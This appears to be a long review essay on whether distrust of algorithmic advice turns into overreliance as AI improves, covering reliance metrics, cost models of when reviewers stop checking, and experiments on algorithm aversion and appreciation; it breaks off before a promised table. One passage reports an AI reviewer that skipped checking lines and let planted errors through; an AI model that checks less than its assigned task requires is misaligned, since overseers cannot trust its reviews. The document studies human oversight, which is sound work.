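# Whether distrust of algorithmic judgment turns into overreliance as AI improves

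## What distrust, reliance and overreliance mean, and how they are measured

Many people now make decisions with advice from a computer. A radiologist reads a mammogram alongside a program's assessment of it, a loan officer sees a credit score, a pilot works through an automated checklist, and someone worried about a rental contract asks a chatbot. In most of these cases, the person makes the final decision. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how people use such advice, and their findings seem to conflict.

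Some studies find that people reject good algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported in *Algorithm Aversion* that forecasters choosing between a human and a statistical algorithm often chose the human, although such algorithms forecast better. Other studies find that people make mistakes by following automated advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulated engine fire that Mosier and colleagues staged for pilots in 1992. Three quarters of the pilots with an automated checklist followed its incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning, while a quarter of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

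AI advisers keep getting more accurate, so it matters whether distrust and overreliance are two stages of one process. According to the erosion account, people start out wary, lose their distrust as they find that the advice is good, and eventually stop checking it. If that is right, the same people, followed for long enough, would give the AI's advice more weight, check it less, and miss a growing share of its errors.

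On the calibration account, people's reliance on a machine rises and falls with its real accuracy. Reliance would also rise with better AI if people's checking were eroding, so a rising trend alone cannot separate calibration from erosion. The two can be told apart when the machine gets worse or meets a kind of case it handles badly, because only calibrated people then rely on it less.

According to the coexistence account, stated distrust and heavy reliance exist side by side from the start, and one does not turn into the other. The same person may say in a survey that AI is untrustworthy and follow its advice later that day. Questionnaire answers would then predict behaviour poorly, and neither the answers nor the behaviour would need to change much over the years.

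The accounts have different implications for human oversight, meaning any arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop an AI system's output or action. If the erosion account is right, oversight weakens as AI improves. If the calibration account is right, oversight can last as long as reviewers can tell how accurate the system is. If the coexistence account is right, oversight may already be weaker than you would expect from the scepticism reviewers express.

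### Trust is a belief, reliance is a behaviour

Distrust and overreliance can coexist only if people can rely on a system without trusting it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, treats trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does. In the review's account, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour, but other factors can intervene along the way. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance.

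People can also rely on advice they do not trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Institutions can also lead people to rely on tools they doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable at predicting future behaviour but preferred to use them because they lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

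In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation in following. Stated trust is therefore informative, but surveys cannot replace records of behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. A correlation measured at one time does not show whether the gap between stated trust and behaviour widens or closes with experience, which is what the three accounts disagree about.

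Lee and See also gave the field its terms for trust that doesn't match a system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They defined calibration as the match between trust and capability, and the less well-known term resolution as how much a person's trust changes when the capability changes. Resolution matters a good deal for a technology that improves every few months. Someone with poor resolution could trust one year's chatbot the right amount and the next year's far too little, because their trust stayed the same while the technology improved.

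### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm less weight than a human adviser of equal or lower accuracy. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when told it comes from an algorithm than when told it comes from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore coined the term in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) to describe how lay people responded to advice when making numeric estimates and forecasts.

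Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation describe whether people give an algorithm's advice less or more weight than a person's, not how much weight it deserves. Suppose a woman moves 30% of the way towards a colleague's estimate and 45% of the way towards the same estimate from an algorithm, but the algorithm is accurate enough that she should have moved 80%. She shows algorithm appreciation but still relies on the algorithm too little, so a finding of appreciation is not enough to show overreliance.

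Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of other available evidence, even when that evidence shows the output is wrong. Complacency, a related problem, means checking a machine too little to notice its failures. Mosier and colleagues distinguished two kinds of error in a 1998 study of pilots, which Jovchevski and colleagues treat as the classic statement. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as the pilots who shut down the good engine did. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. For example, the autopilot lets the altitude drift, no alert sounds, and the pilot does not notice that the altimeter disagrees with the flight plan.

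Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish cases of automation bias by what the person did with the contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the person never looks at it. Their example is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no decision support, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

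In strong automation bias, a person pays attention to the contrary evidence but still follows the machine. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, for example, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and made a correct one wrong in 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates.

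One can object that a pathologist who is unsure of her own count, and who knows that the program is usually good, may be rational rather than biased when she defers to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that calibration depends on how the system performs, not on how confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system has seen few applicants with irregular freelance income, but defers to it about such an applicant anyway. The example is persuasive because the officer has a specific reason to doubt this score, and the pathologists may have had none. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which is a clearer case. Players in a trust game first judged whether a partner would cooperate. Among those who thought the partner very likely would not, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did when advice labelled as AI-generated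 encouraged them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

The difference bears on what could help. Getting people to look at the evidence addresses weak automation bias, but strong automation bias survives looking.

Overreliance means following wrong advice that the person could have recognised as wrong with reasonable checking. Underreliance means rejecting advice that was right and better than the person's own judgment. The condition about reasonable checking excludes errors that nobody could have spotted. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a machine's errors are random and undetectable, a person can do no better than always follow either the machine or their own judgment, whichever is more accurate on average. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly exclude operators with an unreasonable workload from automation bias. That seems fair when assigning blame, but the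 errors still go uncaught.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

Most experiments use a procedure called the judge-advisor system. A participant answers a question, sees advice, and answers again. When the answers are numbers, researchers usually compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 130 has moved 30 of the 40 units toward the advice, a weight of 0.75. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, and a weight of one means adopting it fully. The measure does not take the right answer into account. This person should have moved further if the right answer was 140, and not at all if it was 100.

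When answers are not numbers, researchers measure reliance by counting how often people give the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two common measures. The agreement fraction is how often the final answer matches the AI's, and the switch fraction is how often people adopt the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Suppose a person and an AI initially agree on 80 of 100 cases, and the person switches to the AI's answer on 10 of the other 20. The agreement fraction is 90% and the switch fraction is 50%. A more accurate AI will initially agree more often with a competent person, so the agreement fraction can rise as AI improves even if people's reliance does not change.

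Neither count shows whether people should have followed the advice. To judge that, researchers have to separate right advice from wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues also separate people's right first answers from their wrong ones. They exclude cases where the person and the AI initially agreed, which leaves four outcomes.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
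| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Relative AI reliance measures how often people take the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance measures how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. A single intervention can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice than feature-based explanations did, but less likely to reject wrong advice than having no explanation did. The margins of error on both effects were wide.

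A pooled score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people catch no more of the AI's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that verbal explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

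Researchers have not agreed on how to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues and ten used an older one, which scores only the advice and the final answer. The older approach counts it as overreliance when a person who is already wrong receives wrong advice and stays wrong. Schemmer and colleagues object that the AI did not mislead the person in such a case. The older approach still has some merit for questions about oversight, because an error that the human reviewer misses does harm whether or not the AI caused the reviewer to miss it.

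Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, and that researchers have rarely looked at how reliance develops over time. Twenty of the studies also asked people for a first answer before showing them the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real workplaces have no such step, and that people may anchor on their first answer. If they do, these experiments understate how far people follow advice at work.

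Researchers also criticize how overreliance is defined. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) says the literature does not define appropriate reliance well, and gives the common definition as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this definition leads to contradictions. People working with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers sort the mistakes, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite.

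Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the rate of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases, even at the right overall rate. A person can therefore accept a wrong recommendation without relying on the AI too much. As an AI's advantage over its users grows, the ideal rate approaches 100%, and the main way a reviewer can still help is by picking out the few cases where the AI is wrong.

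### Why an acceptance rate cannot reveal overreliance

Organisations that deploy AI can easily log how often reviewers accept its output, but this acceptance rate is nearly useless for detecting overreliance. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer accepts 990. All 1,000 final decisions are right if she rejected the 10 wrong recommendations, but only 980 are right if she rejected 10 correct ones instead. The acceptance rate is 99% in both cases. A reviewer who rejected 10 recommendations at random would have only about a 10% chance of catching any of the errors.

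Schoeffer and colleagues worked out the general case for yes-or-no decisions. If the AI is right on a share *p* of cases and the reviewer accepts a share *A* that is at least as large, final accuracy can lie anywhere from *p* + *A* − 1 to 1 + *p* − *A*. With both at 70%, the range is 40% to 100%. With both at 99%, it is only 98% to 100%. So as the AI improves, an organisation can learn less about its reviewers' skill even from the accuracy of the final decisions. A reviewer who rejects more than 20 of the 1,000 recommendations will also make the results worse than the program's own, however skilled she is, because only 10 of the recommendations are wrong.

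The share of wrong outputs a reviewer catches distinguishes good reviewers from bad ones. Measuring it requires knowing which outputs were wrong, either because the truth came out later or because someone planted known errors among the real outputs. If a thousand outputs contain only ten errors, each additional miss lowers the share by ten percentage points, so a reliable estimate needs many cases.

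### Choosing an adviser, taking advice and monitoring a machine

Experiments also differ in what they ask people to do. In some, participants choose between a human and an algorithm as their adviser, typically before they know what either will recommend, and researchers measure the share who pick each. In others, participants see a specific recommendation and decide how far to move their answer toward it. In monitoring experiments, a machine does the task and participants have to notice when it fails. There may be no first answer or recommendation, so researchers measure how many failures participants detect.

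Some of the apparent conflict between aversion and automation bias probably arises because studies measure reliance differently. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose a forecaster, whereas Logg and colleagues mostly measured how far people moved towards advice. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, algorithm appreciation weakened. A person can refuse to let an algorithm make a decision and still be influenced by its estimate after seeing it.

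People have fewer chances to act on their distrust when they monitor a machine than when they choose a forecaster. The machine is already running, and to disagree with it they have to look, compare and interrupt, while going along takes no effort. Overseeing an AI system that acts by itself is much closer to monitoring than to choosing a forecaster, so an experiment in which people reject an algorithm at the outset is weak evidence that they would catch its errors later.

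## Models of when a person stops checking an adviser that keeps improving

Checking a machine's work takes time, and as the machine improves, more of that time goes into output that was already right. A small cost model shows when a reviewer would do better to stop. Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *d* the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of a check. The average check prevents a loss of *p* · *d* · *L*, so checking pays only when

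p · d · L > c

Checking therefore stops paying when the error rate falls below c / (d · L).

Suppose a check takes $2 of a reviewer's time and catches half of the errors, and each error that gets through costs $1,000. The threshold is then 2 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.4%. Here is what happens when a machine improves from just above that threshold to just below it:

| | Error rate 0.5% | Error rate 0.39% |
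|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer check? | Yes | No |
| Outputs with an escaped error | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| Expected harm per output | $2.50 | $3.90 |
| Cost of checking per output | $2.00 | $0 |
| Total expected cost per output | $4.50 | $3.90 |

While the reviewer checks, the share of outputs with an uncaught error is p(1 − d). Once she stops, it is p. The improved machine makes 22% fewer errors, but 56% more get through because she no longer checks. The total cost of checks and errors still falls, so a reviewer who bears both is right to stop. If patients or customers bear the errors, though, the improvement leaves them worse off until the error rate falls below 0.25%.

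With a more thorough check, the reviewer stops checking later, but escaped errors rise more sharply when they do. If a $2 check catches 90% of errors, the reviewer keeps checking until the error rate falls to 0.22%, and escaped errors rise tenfold once checking stops.

Reviewers also stop earlier if they bear only part of the loss. If the reviewer in the example stands to lose $100 of the $1,000, her own threshold is 4%. Between 0.4% and 4%, checking is worth its cost overall but not to her. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this reasoning to software review, saying that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, skimming becomes rational even for someone who intends to be careful. It cites research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when verifying it took less effort or when the consequences of an error stood out more, as the model predicts.

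### How checks change as errors become rarer

In the simple model, a person either checks or doesn't, but in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers choose how deeply to check. The first checks cost little and catch obvious errors, while later ones, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert, cost more. Even with this range of choices, small changes in costs or accuracy can change workers' behaviour abruptly. The paper's model also includes the cost of redoing the work when a check finds an error. If a correction costs $200 in the example above, catching an error saves only $800, and the threshold rises from 0.4% to 0.5%.

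*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a similar cost model on an AI reviewer, a version of Anthropic's Claude, which checked financial statements containing planted errors. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours, so checking every line saved time only when the stated error rate was above 4.5%. In the range where the cost model predicts that more errors get through, the escape rate was 22.5%, against zero in the comparison condition. The reviewer caught every planted error in the lines it checked, so the escaped errors were all in lines it hadn't checked. This shows that a reviewer who responds to stated time costs can produce the jump in escaped errors, but not that people respond the same way.

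People may also get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and concludes that highly accurate output can take more effort to verify. In the cost model, *d*, the reviewer's chance of catching an error, then falls along with *p*. If *d* drops from 50% to 25%, the threshold doubles to 0.8%, and she stops checking sooner.

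Total harm can rise even if the error rate falls, because people use the machine more. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI speeds up development. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

### What a clean track record leaves unknown

The reviewer in these examples knows the machine's error rate. In practice she usually has to estimate it from experience, and a short run of good outputs is only weak evidence that the rate is low. If a machine has error rate *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate when she has seen no errors.

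After 100 outputs without an error, the reviewer can rule out error rates above about 3%, but the threshold in the first example was 0.4%. She needs about 750 error-free outputs to rule out rates above that threshold. Few people are likely to wait that long before they form an opinion of a chatbot. A machine that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of producing 100 outputs without a mistake.

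The bound also assumes that she would have noticed any error. If her checks catch only half of the errors, she has to check about 1,500 outputs to reach the same confidence. Outputs she never checks give her no evidence unless she finds out some other way whether they were right. A reviewer who counts every output that caused no complaint as a success can become very confident in a machine whose errors are hard to notice.

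Rare cases cause a similar problem. If one case in a thousand involves an unusual tax rule, there is a 47% chance that 750 outputs include no such case. Even an error-free record would then give the reviewer no evidence of how the machine handles that rule.

Long documents are hard to verify for the same reason. Suppose a report is equally likely to contain no false claims or exactly two. According to *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), a reviewer who finds no errors must have checked 5 claims in a 10-claim report to be at least 80% sure it is clean, but 40 in an 80-claim report. For 90% confidence, the numbers are 7 and 53. AI makes longer reports easier to produce, but the reviewer still has to check a similar fraction of the claims.

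A track record is even less informative when many copies of a model share the same errors. Suppose a thousand law firms use the same model, and it misreads one type of contract clause. They may all receive the same wrong reading, and asking another copy for a second opinion will not help. Thousands of good answers about other clauses are no evidence that the model reads this one correctly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related problem with using AI to check AI. If the two systems fail in the same ways, the share of work that appears verified can stay stable while the share that is sound falls.

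People's beliefs need not follow the 3/n bound. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) models perceived reliability as a weighted average of what people are told about an assistant and what they observe. For example, suppose someone hears that an assistant is right 90% of the time and gives this statement as much weight as 20 observed answers. After 80 correct answers in a row, her estimate is (20 × 0.9 + 80) / 100, or 98%. A warning about errors therefore affects her estimate less as she sees more correct answers. In the model, people check less as perceived reliability rises, and more if they are confident in their own ability.

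Trattner's model also gives a possible reason why checking might not recover if the machine gets worse. People learn to judge claims mainly by checking the evidence themselves, so those who copy a reliable assistant's verdicts get less practice. Trattner supports this with simulations and prior research rather than a new experiment. If it holds for reviewers, a reviewer who has stopped checking would gradually become worse at it. For example, her chance of catching an error might fall from 50% to 25%. If the machine's error rate then rose from 0.39% back to 0.5%, checking would no longer be worth her effort, although it was at that error rate before. This would be erosion even if she judged correctly at every step whether checking was worthwhile.

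### Who should decide as AI improves

Organisations can respond to falling effort by changing who makes the final decision, or by choosing a different AI. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that gives either an employee or an AI the final say over which project to pursue. The employee can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The AI identifies the organisation's best project with probability *E*, at no extra cost. If the one with the final say finds nothing, the organisation uses the other's recommendation. The employee's favourite project also benefits the organisation, but less than the best one does.

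The employee puts in less effort as the AI improves, because her work makes no difference when the AI's choice prevails and matters less when the AI offers an acceptable alternative. Her effort falls further if the AI has the final say. In a simple version given by Athey and colleagues, E is the probability that the AI succeeds, and β is how much the employee values the organisation's best project relative to her own favourite. She finds out the projects' value with probability 1 − βE when she has the final say and 1 − E when the AI has it. If β is 0.5 and the AI succeeds 80% of the time, these probabilities are 60% and 20%.

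A better AI can therefore leave the organisation worse off. Suppose the employee's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the organisation as the best one. In the simple version, she always finds her favourite without an AI, so the organisation gets 80%. With an AI that has the final say and succeeds 37.5% of the time, the organisation gets only about 69% on average, because the employee works less and the AI does not make up the difference. The organisation does better with the AI than without it only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time.

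Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation that needs an employee's effort may prefer an AI less reliable than the best available. It may even choose one biased towards projects the employee dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them. If a nearly perfect and unbiased AI is available, the organisation should let it make the final decision. The organisation should leave the decision to the employee, and keep improving the AI, when the AI is still weak, her interests are close to the organisation's, and her effort depends little on the AI's quality.

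In the basic model, however, the AI either identifies the best project or offers nothing. It never confidently recommends a bad project, so the employee's effort goes into filling gaps, not catching errors. Reviewers of real AI systems often get no signal that the AI needs help. The model gives a good reason to expect effort to fall as AI improves, but it probably understates what the organisation loses as a result.

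### Reviewers who never learn whether the machine is better

Athey and colleagues assume that everyone knows how good the AI is. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) ask whether a person supervising a machine would ever learn how good it is. In their example, a doctor decides whether to perform biopsies, with recommendations from a machine that may be better or worse than she is. She learns whether the machine was right only if she performs the biopsy. When she doesn't, her opinion of the machine stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

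A doctor who learns only from the biopsies she performs can stay undecided forever about a machine that is better. Suppose her machine classifies 90% of both sick and healthy patients correctly, but she thinks it might be a worse one that classifies only 70% correctly. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are sick. If she follows the machine, she performs biopsies on 90 sick patients and 90 healthy ones. Each false alarm is strong evidence that she has the worse machine, while each correct detection is only weak evidence that she has the better one. She never counts the 810 healthy patients whom the machine correctly cleared. Her confidence falls until she starts relying on her own judgment again. She then performs biopsies that the machine advised against, and many of those patients turn out to be healthy, so her confidence recovers and the cycle repeats.

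When the disease is common, the doctor can make the opposite mistake and become certain that the worse machine is better than she is. Most of its positive recommendations are then correct, and if she follows it, she never sees the cases it missed. With the accuracies above, de Véricourt and Gurkan's formulas imply that she never settles on the better machine if fewer than about 33% of patients are sick, and that she may come to trust the worse one if more than about 65% are.

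A person who saw the outcome of every case would eventually learn how good the machine is. She would also learn this without seeing the outcomes if she correctly used all the available information, including how often she and the machine disagreed. If she does neither and gives too much weight to the machine's mistakes, she can end up certain that a better machine is worse.

These results make the evidence on algorithm aversion harder to interpret. A doctor who regularly overrides a better machine may not dislike algorithms. She may be seeing an unrepresentative sample of outcomes. The model also shows that reliance can follow accuracy, as in the calibration account, only if sensible reviewers also receive evidence about accuracy. The evidence they see depends on their own decisions.

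### Predicting how people respond to a better AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky took a more empirical approach in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026). They measured how often people reached the right answer at each probability the AI gave them, and used these results to predict how people would perform under other designs. This avoids modelling trust, biases and effort separately, but it only works if people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever design produced it.

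They tested the method on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. For each statement, participants saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and saw the right answer after each statement.

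People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but they were right about different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it.

Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability of being true than when it gave 50%. In the second stage, seeing the AI's probability reduced effort by 9–11% on average compared with working without it, a smaller effect than the nearly 40% that Dell'Acqua found in an experiment with recruiters. The fall in effort made little difference to the quality of people's own information. The decline in quality was clearest on statements the AI rated as probably false, where the chance of getting the right answer from their own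 information alone fell by 2.7 percentage points.

The same people checked less and still overrode the AI too often, so less checking does not necessarily mean more deference. An organisation that measured only how long reviewers spent on each case would have seen what looked like overreliance in people who should have followed the AI more. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the excessive overriding mostly to people's overconfidence in their own information. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight would add only 0.1.

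The second stage compared five designs, and the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The best design let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's probabilities. It reached 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people decided everything with the AI's help. The result was almost the same when people weren't shown the probabilities for their cases.

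Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. With web search, it classified 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. Of 20 apparent mistakes that the researchers examined, 12 involved wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset. They predicted that people would be 83.0% accurate if they made every decision with the model's help. The best design would still send 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

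These forecasts assume that people would treat a stated probability of 95% from the new model exactly as they treated one from GPT-4o. That may be reasonable for people who use the new model for an hour. But if the erosion account is right, people who had worked with it for a year would respond differently, and an experiment with 30 or 40 statements per person cannot rule that out. The forecasts also cover only average accuracy, whereas an organisation worried about a few very serious errors would need to know how many of those errors people catch.

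### When reduced checking is a mistake

Checking less is rational when the error rate really is below the reviewer's threshold, she has good evidence of this, and her threshold reflects everyone's losses. The errors she then misses need not count as overreliance, since a reasonable reviewer would skip checks whose benefit doesn't justify the effort.

Stopping all checks because the average error rate is low is a mistake. Suppose 90% of a reviewer's cases are routine and the machine gets 0.1% of them wrong, while the other 10% are unusual and it gets 2% of those wrong. The average error rate is 0.29%, below the 0.4% threshold in the first example, but checking an unusual case costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $10. She should therefore check only the unusual cases, which contain 69% of all the errors, but she can do so only if she can identify them.

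Stopping entirely also removes the evidence she would need to notice that the machine had become worse. A check can be worth more than the error it might catch, because she also learns something about future cases. But occasional checks provide this information slowly. If the error rate rises to 1% and each check catches half of the errors, she needs about 600 checks for a 95% chance of finding even one. A reviewer who checks one output in a hundred would go through about 60,000 outputs to make that many checks. Where errors are serious, organisations need a faster way to detect a decline than occasional checks.

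### Observations that would separate the three accounts

Even if checking falls while the machine's accuracy stays the same, that does not separate erosion from calibration, because a growing record of correct answers gives a careful reviewer a reason to check less. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by telling reviewers the true error rate from the start and whenever it changes. The accounts then make different predictions:

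| Observation | Erosion | Calibration | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks of use | Distrust goes with frequent checking | Checking matches the stated error rate | Distrust goes with little checking |
| Months of use at a constant error rate | Checking keeps falling | Checking stays about level | Neither trust nor checking changes much |
| The machine gets worse, and reviewers know | Checking stays low | Checking recovers | Stated trust may fall, but checking changes little |

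Researchers would also need to keep the effort a check takes and the loss from an error constant, since a change in either can alter how much a calibrated reviewer checks. They should measure skill separately by asking reviewers to find known errors without the machine's advice. If checking stays low after the machine gets worse, the skill test would show whether reviewers have stopped looking out of habit or can no longer find errors. Reminders or payments might get the first group checking again, but the second would need practice first.

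## One-off experiments on choosing an adviser and following its advice

Most experiments on algorithmic advice take less than an hour. Participants use an adviser for the first time and make a few decisions for small sums of money. Researchers can see how people react to an algorithm's errors and whether those who say they prefer a human adviser act on that preference, but they cannot watch people grow used to the algorithm.

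### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from the best-known of these experiments. In the first of five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people in a university laboratory to play an MBA admissions officer. Participants saw eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and essay quality, and forecast how the student had later ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts.

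The researchers varied what people knew about their own accuracy and the model's. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. Another saw the model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results, and a third saw both their own results and the model's. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for 10 more students. They earned $1 for each counted forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all 10 students, so nobody could use the model for only some of them.

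On average, the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 and their own $1.38. Yet people who had watched the model perform were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. The later studies changed the task, the payment or the human alternative:

| Study | Participants | Forecast | Alternative to the model | Extra error in the human forecasts | Fall in the share betting on the model |
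|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA students' success | Own forecasts | 15% | About 40 points |
| 2 | 206 | MBA students' success | Own forecasts | 29% | No comparison group |
| 3a | 410 | Air passengers by US state | Own forecasts | 97% | About 13 points |
| 3b | 1,036 | Air passengers by US state | Own forecasts | 90% | About 15 points |
| 4 | 354 | MBA students' success | Another participant's forecasts | 15% | About 23 points |

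The last column compares people who saw both forecasters perform with people who never saw the model perform. Its figures are approximations from the published test statistics. Study 3b repeated Study 3a with more people because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and it found the effect again.

Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better. Even these people bet on it less often than those who had never seen it perform, although in Study 3a the difference could have been due to chance.

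The fall was smaller in the airline studies, where the human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error. The task and the kind of participant also differed, so this is only a hint that a large advantage offsets people's reaction to errors. Dietvorst and colleagues expected that a large enough advantage would win people over. They did not think the question urgent, because algorithms rarely beat human forecasters by more than the model in their studies did, but it is more urgent for today's AI systems.

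Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster on a five-point scale. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.7 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's results lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

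These experiments did not, however, show people the same mistakes labelled as a model's or a person's, and people expected more of the model from the start. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. People who had seen the model's forecasts expected it to get about 15 right, so part of their loss of confidence corrected an overestimate.

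The correction doesn't explain the bets. People who had seen both forecasters in Study 3b thought the model was off by 6.5 ranks on average, when it was off by about 4.4. The control group's guess of 5.1 was closer. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters bet on the human. Among people in Study 3b who expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

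This kind of aversion depends on visible errors. A forecast of someone's percentile is nearly always somewhat wrong, so everyone who watched the model saw it err. But someone who sees 15 yes-or-no answers from an AI that is right 99% of the time has a 14% chance of being shown a mistake, which she might not recognise. Aversion could therefore become rarer as AI improves, even if people remain as intolerant of the errors they notice.

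### The option to overrule

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. In the first study, 288 participants forecast how 20 real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They learned that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. That rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

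People who could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average, and only 39% of those who could overrule ten forecasts overruled all ten. Both groups earned more than people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, because more of them used the model. In a later study, the share of people choosing the model did not depend on how large an adjustment the researchers allowed. In another, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, kept their confidence in the model after it erred, and were more willing to keep using it.

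These results are a slight concern for human oversight. People relied on the model more when they could overrule it, even when they could change very little. Giving staff an override button may make them accept a system more readily, whether or not they ever catch an error with it. Dietvorst and colleagues saw this as a benefit, and it is one for average accuracy, since people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse.

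### The same advice under two labels

To test for algorithm appreciation, Logg and colleagues averaged many people's estimates and presented the average either as the view of other people or as the output of an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The table gives the average weight of advice under each label, and the effect size *d*, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation:

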